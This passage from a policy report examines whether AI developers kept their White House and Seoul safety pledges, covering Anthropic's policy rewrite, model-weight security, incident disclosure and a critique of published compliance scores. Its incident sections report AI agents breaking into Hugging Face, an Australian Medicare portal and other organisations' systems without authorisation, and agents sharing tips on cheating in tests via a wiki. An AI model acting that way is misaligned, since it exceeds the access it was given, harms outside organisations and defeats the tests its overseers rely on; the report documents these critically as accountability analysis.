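The new promise is even harder to check than the old one. An outsider would have to know about the unreleased models of Anthropic and its competitors, the safeguards on all of them, and what Anthropic knew about its competitors at the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

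In July 2026 Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that view, but anyone can check the finding against dated copies of the companies' frameworks. In December 2025, for example, METR could still quote Meta's promise to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk.

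Google DeepMind's current framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's model adds little risk. This reasoning is fair for any single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for the rest.

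### Did the companies give their reasons?

The Seoul text requires companies to publish updates, with reasons, when they change their approach. Anthropic has largely done this. It published a long explanation of its February rewrite, and its policy contains a changelog going back to 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) explained its changes in a post that it later extended to cover the April update.

The record has gaps, though. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy. They point out that the new text drops radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller updates, but its list of versions shows none for the February rewrite, the most important change. The two documents differ so much that a comparison might have been unreadable.

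### Does a company that rewrites its threshold comply?

A company that changes a threshold and explains why has kept the Seoul promise about updates. Whether it still meets paragraph IV depends on how much of the pledge companies may change. The pledge allows their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve. On a broad reading, this includes the promise not to deploy, so a company could abandon that promise by publishing a good explanation. On a narrower reading, companies may change how they set thresholds and choose safeguards, but must keep some level of risk at which they would stop. The narrower reading is more plausible because the broad one would reduce the pledge to a duty to explain changes.

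On that reading, Anthropic's current policy fits paragraph IV badly. It contains no firm commitment to hold back a model whose risks remain too high, except in the two situations involving competitors. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and that competitors' behaviour is one of them. It could add that rewriting its policy didn't cancel its signature on the pledge. According to the policy, the situation that prompted the change, in which Anthropic would have to pause while others continued development, has not yet arisen. The objection is therefore to the written plan, not to the release of any particular model.

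Anthropic's new policy could make a future breach easier to prove. The company now promises regular risk reports in which it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If Anthropic called a model's risks intolerable in one of those reports and deployed the model anyway, outsiders would have the company's own admission, which they normally lack.

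### The defence that early thresholds were poorly drawn

Anthropic's main defence of redrawing its thresholds is that the old ones didn't work. It says it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

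The old thresholds may also have discouraged companies from recognizing when a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a crossing would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare one. They were initially critical of the rewrite but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also note that a footnote to the old promise had always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

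Few readers seem to have seen the footnote as central to the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

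The defence is strong, but it covers only half of the change. Ambiguous measurements are a reason to define a threshold better, not to remove what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic justifies that removal with a separate argument about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be right, but competition was already a known problem when Anthropic signed the Seoul pledge in 2024.

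The timing also raises suspicion, because Anthropic removed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work only two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out having crossed it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the overall change for about a year, so the admission probably didn't cause that change. But outsiders know about those earlier discussions only through his account.

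An older and much smaller case shows why the dates matter. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed evaluations three days later than its policy required, and in the same update it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, as the company argued. But anyone who judged the late evaluations by the new policy would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders should therefore judge each decision by the version of the policy in force when the company made it, and keep a copy of that version.

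## Which promises cannot be judged from outside, and is the cause secrecy or vagueness?

Outsiders can judge very few of the remaining promises, which concern security, information sharing, research and resources. We can separate secrecy from vagueness by imagining an auditor who can read every company file and question all the staff. Only a vaguely worded promise would still leave this auditor unsure whether the company had kept it.

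| Provision | Journalists | Researchers | Governments | Sufficiency standard | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to model weights (White House 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Clear, barely | Secrecy |
| Run an insider-threat programme (White House 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Partial | Secrecy |
| Keep the weights in a secure environment (White House 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Partial | Secrecy |
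| Establish or join a forum on safety standards (White House 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Clear | None |
| Pass on warnings about risks (White House 2) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | Partial | Secrecy |
| Give governments details that the public can't have (Seoul VII) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | Partial | Secrecy |
| Prioritise research on societal risks (White House 7) | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | Vagueness |
| Develop AI for society's greatest challenges (White House 8) | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | Vagueness |
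| Keep investing in risk management (Seoul V) | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | Vagueness |
| Assign sufficient resources (Seoul VI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Vagueness |

Three of the vague promises score 2 for access because companies publish papers and announce projects, although outsiders rarely see the budgets.

### Three safeguards for model weights

Commitment 3 is mainly about preventing theft of model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back.

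The companies promised that only employees who need a model's files would have access to them. Most staff can work with a model by sending it requests, as customers do, which doesn't let them copy it. Only the people who train the model or run its servers need to reach the files. Spies could use a published list of those people to choose whom to bribe or deceive.

An insider-threat programme looks for employees who misuse their access. It typically combines background checks, logs of who opened or copied which files, and alarms for unusual behaviour. The alarm settings have to stay secret. If employees knew that copying 50 gigabytes in a day set off an alarm, a thief could copy 40 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in 25 days.

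The companies also promised to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". This could mean encrypting the files, cutting the servers off from the open internet, and limiting how much data can leave them. Publishing a network diagram or a list of software versions would show an attacker where to start.

Companies can keep more secret than security requires, though. An old rule in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that rule, a company could safely disclose that it encrypts its weights and requires two people to approve any copy. It would still have reason to keep names, alarm settings and network layouts secret, because they are more like the key.

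A company could also name the security standard it follows. That would turn "appropriately secure" into a list of requirements, although outsiders would still have to trust the company's claim that it met them. A certificate from an outside auditor would be independent evidence, but under ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, the company chooses which parts of its business the audit covers. A certificate for its customer service systems may not show whether the servers that hold unreleased models are secure. A certificate that covered those servers would raise the journalists' score to 2.

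Companies could also publish a count of security incidents, but it would be hard to interpret. Zero incidents could mean strong defences or weak detection, and a company that improved its detection would probably report more incidents.

### How past breaches became known

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

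The intrusion happened before OpenAI signed the White House commitments and didn't involve model weights, so it didn't breach commitment 3. OpenAI considered disclosure unnecessary because the hacker had stolen no user or partner data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. That reasoning is more troubling than the intrusion, because a company that applied only this test wouldn't have to announce the theft of model weights, which are neither user nor partner data.

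The intrusion prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo warning that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following spring and said the memo wasn't the reason (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). The memo is independent evidence about security at OpenAI, but one employee's opinion of one company isn't enough to raise the general score.

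In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' systems during developers' internal work. The table draws on Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

| Incident | Who told the public | What the developer did |
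|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Confirmed the incident five days later |
| Anthropic agents compromise at least three organisations | Anthropic | Did not name the organisations |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki to share tips on cheating in tests | Reuters | Confirmed the incident after the report |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government portal | The Australian prime minister | Had emailed the affected agency 13 days earlier |

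These incidents are mainly evidence about how companies share warnings, because the agents attacked other organisations' systems, not the developers' stores of weights. One partial exception was a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to examine the separate Hugging Face attack, but Nolan reports that their review excluded this compromise. Outsiders know that it happened, but they can't tell from that alone whether any model weights were at risk.

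### Joining a forum and passing on a warning

In commitment 2, companies promise to "work toward" sharing information. Their firmest promise there is to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards. Anyone can check this, because forums normally name their members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month they signed the pledge. But according to the commitment, such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about threats, so a company could belong to one for years without sharing any.

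Journalists and researchers usually hear about a company's warnings only if the company mentions them. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't check that number or find out who should have been warned but wasn't. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified at the same inquiry that the company had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

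Governments score 2 because they know what they receive but not what a company withholds. The same limit applies to the private details that companies promise to share under Seoul paragraph VII. A government can notice a gap if it was expecting something specific, such as the early access to models that developers had promised the British institute, but not if a company fails to report an incident the government has never heard of.

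Sometimes a company doesn't report an incident because it doesn't know about it. OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Until then, it couldn't have warned anyone. Outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether it is hiding an incident or failed to detect one.

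Officials can also withhold what companies tell them. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but wouldn't say when. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. If those deadlines applied, the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met them, though the Commission could.

### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

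The best evidence on how a warning is passed on comes from Australia, where the government had to release nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. An OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual medical records. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

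| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 24 July | Australia's signals intelligence agency publishes a notice about the Hugging Face attack |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the Medicare breach internally, after reviewing past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
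| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York |

The July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) shows that a capable government may know little. The agency was warning businesses about AI agents five weeks after an agent had broken into an Australian government system.

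Australia received no warning for 83 days. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for up to 54 of those days. For at least 29, it knew and told no one in the Australian government, and only this part of the delay is a failure to share information. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that an early warning with partial information was better. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government added a further delay, because the prime minister's office heard nothing until nine days after the email arrived.

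Waiting for more facts is a weaker defence because the eventual warning was inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, it publicly listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

Australian officials could check part of what happened themselves, because the agent had broken into their server. But they weren't confident that they knew what it had done there until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

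OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to report. Its agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig report that the company judged this incident didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". A government can dispute such a judgement only if it finds out about the incident.

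It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke either pledge. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Australia isn't its home government under the Seoul text and counts only if OpenAI regards it as another "trusted actor". Paragraph VII also concerns how companies carry out their safety commitments and doesn't clearly cover notices to the victims of an incident. White House commitment 2 fits better because it mentions governments in general. OpenAI accepts that it should have told Australia in mid-August, but neither text sets a deadline that the 29-day wait would have missed.

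Officials in a company's home country may not learn much more than other outsiders. On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they had "recently become aware" of an incident in which its model gained unauthorised access to several networks. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. However, the term "home government" in the Seoul text may not include state officials or individual legislators.

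### Why full access wouldn't settle the vague promises

Under commitment 7, companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, but the commitment doesn't specify what this research should take priority over. Suppose the imaginary auditor finds that a company spent 1% of its research budget on bias and privacy in 2023 and 2% in 2026. The share has doubled, but 98% of the money still goes elsewhere, so even with full knowledge of the spending, the auditor can't say whether the company kept its promise.

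Commitment 8 is even easier to satisfy. It lists "combating cyber threats" among society's greatest challenges. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in its *Safety* newsroom. The product seems to meet the commitment, although OpenAI might well have sold it anyway. Almost any large developer could cite a customer who uses its models for medical research or climate science.

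In paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risks. A company that cut this spending from $100 million a year to $1 million would still be investing, so even outsiders who saw its accounts could not prove a breach. Only a company that stopped investing altogether would clearly break the promise.

### "Protecting children"

Under commitment 7, companies "commit generally" to several goals, including protecting children. OpenAI published a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026. A supporter and a critic could both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the company is keeping its promise. The supporter could cite the report and protections as proof that it is. The critic could reply that the company signed in July 2023, and that if it needed new protections, the old ones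 weren't good enough.

An auditor could find out how often the company mistakes a teenager for an adult, which protections it rejected, and what they would have cost. But the auditor would still need to know which harms count and how much protection is enough. Two companies could adopt opposite policies and both claim to comply. One might alert parents when a teenager tells a chatbot about self-harm, while the other keeps the conversation private so that teenagers will keep asking for help. Choosing between these policies requires a judgement about children's welfare that the commitment doesn't provide.

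### "Sufficient resources"

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024, three months after the company signed the Seoul pledge. The departures suggest that OpenAI may have broken its promise of sufficient resources, but they don't prove it, because other teams may have done the work the pledge requires and the company may have hired replacements. A complete staff list would settle both points, but it wouldn't show how many people were enough.

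Large sums are no easier to judge. In autumn 2026 OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 dedicated processors, to search its records for incidents involving its agents. It has also announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent safety research, equal to about 15 days of spending on the search. Either amount could be generous or inadequate, depending on the size of the problem.

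"Sufficient" can be given a meaning from paragraph VI, which requires enough resources for the company to adhere to paragraphs I to V. A company that skipped a risk assessment because it had nobody to carry it out would plainly have insufficient resources. But skipping the assessment would already break paragraph I, so on this reading the promise of resources adds very little.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

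A number can make a promise less vague. In July 2023, separately from the White House pledge, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years, for research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It announced a new Superalignment team to do this work, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. The sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their shares in the company if they criticised it. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, had said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Tech Brew reports that in 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%.

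The leaks got past the secrecy, but the promise was still too vague to judge. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would fall far short under the first two readings but be on schedule under the third.

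The promise also covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October 2026 that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now goes to improving alignment (getting models to act as people intend). OpenAI's total has almost certainly at least doubled since 2023, so 10% of today's total would be at least as much as 20% of the old one.

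Whether this spending counts depends on what OpenAI promised to spend the computing power on. Improving the alignment of current models isn't obviously the same as research on controlling superhuman ones. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the computing power used to watch models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could truthfully quote that figure as "20% for safety", even though monitoring is a safeguard and not research.

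Even so, because OpenAI had announced a number, the team's members could say that they had received far less, which nobody could have shown about a promise of "sufficient resources". But the number wasn't precise enough to settle the argument. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

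## What do published compliance scores measure when evidence is missing?

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on how well they had kept their pledge, and the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety more broadly. Both had to decide how to treat cases where they found no evidence that a company had done something. For some companies, that decision affects the score more than anything in the documents.

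### How the sixteen signatories were scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the pledge, and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each. Scoring sixteen companies took 480 judgements. They used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, policies and blog posts. Press reports, leaks and other people's research didn't count, whether they helped a company or hurt it. Two of the four authors scored every indicator independently, with a source and a quotation for each score, and all four discussed the disagreements.

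A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. The mean score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the average for each commitment from the August 2025 preprint.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
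| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| 4. Bounties | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

It would be easy to conclude that companies are good at watermarking and bad at security. The scoring rules make both conclusions unsafe.

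### What a zero means

A company got a 1 on an indicator if the search found company documents showing that it had met the indicator, and a 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing about it, or that it published something too vague to count.

The appendix to the preprint gives a reason for each score, and many zeros are of the last kind. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a 0 for internal red-teaming because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Stability AI described red-teaming on a model card but got a 0 on the same indicator because it didn't distinguish its staff's work from outsiders' work. Inflection said that it restricted access to data and code but got a 0 for restricting access to model weights because it didn't mention them.

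Nvidia and Salesforce both sell tools that detect insider threats. Both scored 0 on whether they have an insider-threat programme, because neither clearly said that it used such tools to protect its own AI systems. At least one of them probably does. For OpenAI's insider-threat programme, the appendix records "No evidence found" and cites an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". A job advert doesn't prove that OpenAI has a programme, but it gives no reason to think that it lacks one.

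Other zeros are much stronger evidence of a broken promise. OpenAI also got a 0 for reporting appropriate uses of its models, because its usage policies list only forbidden uses. The company promised to publish this information, so if the documents don't contain it, the company hasn't kept the promise, assuming that the model is in scope and the search was thorough.

Wang and colleagues did not accept every claim that companies made. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. It got a 0 because the indicators require sharing beyond what is already public. Salesforce also got a 0 for its bug bounty, because it didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

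### What a one means

Eight of the sixteen companies make no models that generate audio or images. Wang and colleagues gave these companies full marks for watermarking, a combined 32 credits, on the grounds that the commitment didn't apply to them. The other eight earned 27 of a possible 32 credits, or 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

According to the appendix, the scorers similarly gave Palantir all three security indicators by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier model developer. They gave Scale AI, which they also scored on a software product, zeros on all three. Counting these defaults, Palantir met 14 indicators, half of which concern things it doesn't make.

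The study counts a promise as kept if it doesn't apply to the company, and as broken if outsiders can't see whether it was kept. If we leave out all 35 default credits and the indicators they belong to, the mean falls from 53% to just under 50%. Some companies' scores fall much more, such as Inflection's, which drops from 37% to 27%.

A company can also score a 1 for a very modest act. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though they point out that the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They deliberately credited any constructive step, even when the same company was doing something that worked against it. They had few better options, given how little the pledge specifies, but a reader who sees a 1 under "protect children" will probably assume the company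 did more.

The bounty scores, by contrast, understate compliance. Companies promised either to set up a bounty, contest or prize or to include AI systems in an existing bounty, but the study scores the two options as separate indicators. Meta got 50% for adding its language models to its existing bounty, although the pledge required nothing more. If either option were enough, eight of the sixteen companies would pass, and the average would be 50% instead of 34%.

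The score also depends on which model is assessed. The scorers used each company's flagship, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. Microsoft lost a credit because the Phi-4 report had no safety results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the July 2023 wording that Microsoft signed covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so it probably didn't apply to Phi-4.

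### Would other scorers have reached the same results?

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement". But two people scoring at random would also agree quite often, so a fairer measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The paper doesn't include one, so the following calculation is this report's own.

Suppose each scorer awards a 1 about 53% of the time. By chance, both would award a 1 in 0.53² of cases and both a 0 in 0.47² of cases, which comes to about 0.50. The corrected figure, known as Cohen's kappa, is then

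(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

The scorers thus achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, where "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. The exact figure depends on how often each scorer awarded a 1, which the paper doesn't report. If both did so 70% of the time, the figure would be 0.42.

The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company. The four authors settled them by discussion, which presumably removed some plain mistakes, so the final scores should be more reliable than either scorer's first attempt. Still, a different pair of scorers could easily have reversed Cohere's two-indicator lead over Adobe, though the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for that.

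Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements mainly on the pledge's ambiguous wording and on differences in how much detail the companies publish. Better training for scorers would not fix either problem.

Rankings also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only two cover bounties, so a company that writes thorough model cards has an advantage. If each commitment counts equally, the preprint's mean falls from 52% to 48%, and Microsoft moves from one indicator behind Google to slightly ahead.

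### Why the preprint and the conference version differ

The study was published as a preprint and as a shorter AI ethics conference paper, and the numbers in the two versions don't match. Some of the differences come from new scoring decisions and others from mistakes in the text. Readers can tell which are which from the preprint's table of indicators.

| Figure | Preprint text | Conference text | What the indicators show |
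|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% in both |
| Google | 80.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% in both |
| Microsoft | 83.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% in both |
| Mean of all companies | 52.3% | 53.3% (54% in the abstract) | 251 credits, later 256 |
| Security of model weights | 16.7% | 22.9% (17% in the abstract) | 8 credits, later 11 |

The preprint gives Anthropic, Google and Microsoft higher scores in its text than in its table, though nobody rescored them. Its mean of 52.3% can be reproduced only from the scores in the table.

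The real changes amount to five extra credits. Palantir received three of them by default, for security. The other two are for sharing information with other companies, and they raised the number of companies with that credit from seven to nine. One went to Salesforce, and the averages for each group of signatories imply that the second went to another company that signed in September 2023.

Palantir's defaults explain the puzzling security average. There are 48 security judgements, three for each of sixteen companies, and Palantir's three credits would raise the average from 8/48 (16.7%) to 11/48 (22.9%). The conference paper reports the higher average but repeats the preprint's statement that eleven companies scored 0% and none got full marks. That statement can't be right if Palantir got all three credits, because ten companies would then have scored 0% and one 100%. The paper's list of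 company scores also still has Palantir at 36.7%, when the three credits would put it at 46.7%.

It makes sense to leave Palantir out of the security average. The other fifteen companies earned 8 of 45 credits, or 17.8%, so the 17% in both abstracts is approximately right. These errors don't affect the study's main findings, but anyone quoting a company's score should take it from the table. We can find the errors only because Wang and colleagues published their individual judgements.

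### How high or low could OpenAI and Apple really score?

We can account for missing evidence by giving each company a range instead of a single score. The low end is the score the company would get if it had broken every promise for which evidence is missing, and the high end is the score it would get if it had kept them all.

The width of the range depends on which gaps count as missing evidence. An indicator is treated here as *hidden* if a company could meet it fully and leave nothing for the public to see. By that test, eleven of the 30 are hidden:

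- the three on red-teaming;
- the three on sharing information about risks, as opposed to joining a forum;
- the three on model weights;
- developing a tool to detect the company's own content;
- empowering the trust and safety team, which deals with abuse of a company's products.

Without the default credits, the sixteen companies together earned 60% of the available credits on visible indicators and 32% on hidden ones. This gap may well exist because companies neglect promises that nobody can check, but it would also appear if they kept both kinds of promise equally well and published less about the hidden kind. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

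| How missing evidence is treated | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study: no evidence means 0 | 83% | 13% |
| Every undocumented indicator is unknown | 83–100% | 13–100% |
| Only undocumented hidden indicators are unknown | 83–90% | 13–50% |
| Credits for hidden indicators also need independent evidence | 60–90% | 13–50% |

Treating every undocumented indicator as unknown gives Apple a range of possible scores so wide that it could have outperformed OpenAI. This is too generous, because Apple promised to publish certain facts about its models, and the scorers looked for them and didn't find them. Those indicators can be scored as unmet.

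In the third row, a gap on a visible indicator counts as a failure. Only two of OpenAI's five gaps are hidden, those on its insider-threat programme and its trust and safety team. The other three concern the limitations of its models, their suitable uses, and help for citizens who want to understand AI. Eleven of Apple's 26 gaps are hidden. The two companies' ranges no longer overlap, so OpenAI did better even on the assumptions most favourable to Apple.

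In the last row, we apply the same scepticism to the credits a company did receive. OpenAI has nine credits for hidden indicators, two of which have outside support. The American and British institutes tested its o1 model before release and published the results, which supports the credits for external red-teaming and for sharing information with a government. The other seven rest on documents from OpenAI or on its membership of the Frontier Model Forum. They cover internal red-teaming, the range of risks tested, two safeguards for model weights, two kinds of information sharing and the detection tool. Withdrawing these seven leaves OpenAI with 18 firm credits, or 60%. Apple loses nothing because it had no credits for hidden indicators.

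OpenAI's lead over Apple could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 77 percentage points. OpenAI stays ahead throughout that range, but this depends on how we sort the indicators. For example, an imperceptible watermark can also be hidden. If we moved the two watermarking indicators to the hidden group and found no outside test of OpenAI's marks, Apple's ceiling would rise to 57%, OpenAI's floor would fall to 53%, and the ranges would overlap again.

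All eight credits that companies earned for security rest on their own descriptions of their systems, so the 17% security score measures what companies have written. If those descriptions don't count as evidence, the true average could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### When is silence evidence?

When a company doesn't mention a hidden promise, the ranges treat its compliance as completely unknown. But silence is often evidence that the company isn't keeping the promise, and this evidence is stronger when more of the companies that do keep it would say so.

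Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 companies keep a promise and 50 break it. If 60% of those that keep it publish evidence, and 10% of those that break it publish something that looks like evidence, then 20 companies that keep the promise are silent, and so are 45 that break it. The probability that a randomly chosen silent company keeps the promise is 20/65, or about 31%, compared with 50% for all the companies, so silence is a fair reason for suspicion.

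If only 20% of the compliant companies publish anything, perhaps because their security staff object, then 40 compliant companies are silent along with the same 45 others. The probability that a silent company is compliant is then 40/85, or 0.47, so silence is almost no evidence either way. If 95% of compliant companies would publish, the probability falls to about 0.05.

A bounty can't work unless outsiders know about it, so a company that hasn't announced one probably doesn't have one. Silence about an insider-threat programme is probably weaker evidence that a company lacks one. Only Anthropic said it had such a programme, but large technology companies have valuable secrets and good reason to watch for employees who might steal them. The study gives a 0 in both cases.

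Publishing the scores can also change how companies behave. Those with a good record have more reason to describe it, which makes silence more suspicious, but the others have more reason to publish reassuring web pages. With the first set of invented numbers, a company that publishes evidence has a 0.86 probability of keeping the promise. If 40% of the non-compliant companies learn to produce similar documents, that probability falls to 0.60. Companies can raise their scores through better writing alone, and over time this makes every score less informative.

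### The case for scoring disclosure

Wang and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They acknowledge that companies may keep promises without publishing evidence, that secrecy about security can be justified, and that companies are sometimes not authorized to disclose what they have shared with a government. They give several reasons for scoring disclosure anyway.

Their argument is partly about fairness. The commitments were public and high-profile, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them by what they disclose. Using only company documents also treats all sixteen alike, since each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Relying on leaks would put companies whose staff leak more at a disadvantage.

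Their best argument concerns security. For each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, and none of these companies seems to have suffered for it. Anthropic, for example, could say that it had an insider-risk programme without explaining how the programme works. If such disclosures did no harm, the other companies could probably say as much without helping a thief, and they can fairly be criticised for choosing not to.

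All of this justifies scoring companies on transparency, but that score doesn't measure compliance, because under most of the commitments the companies never promised to publish anything. The study found that Apple had published evidence of keeping four of its commitments. But because the paper's title asks whether companies "make good on" their commitments, a reader who sees Apple's score of 13% could easily conclude that Apple broke most of them.

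The study is stronger as an argument about how to write pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient, and that companies report on what they did under each one, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and the steps it has taken on each, but note that the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met them.

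Another of the study's findings holds up fairly well. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74% against 41% for the rest. Membership itself earned each of them two credits, which explains some of the gap, but if we drop those two indicators for every company, the averages are still 73% and 42%. The Forum's members clearly publish more than the other signatories, but the scores don't show whether they also do more.

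### The Future of Life Institute's grades

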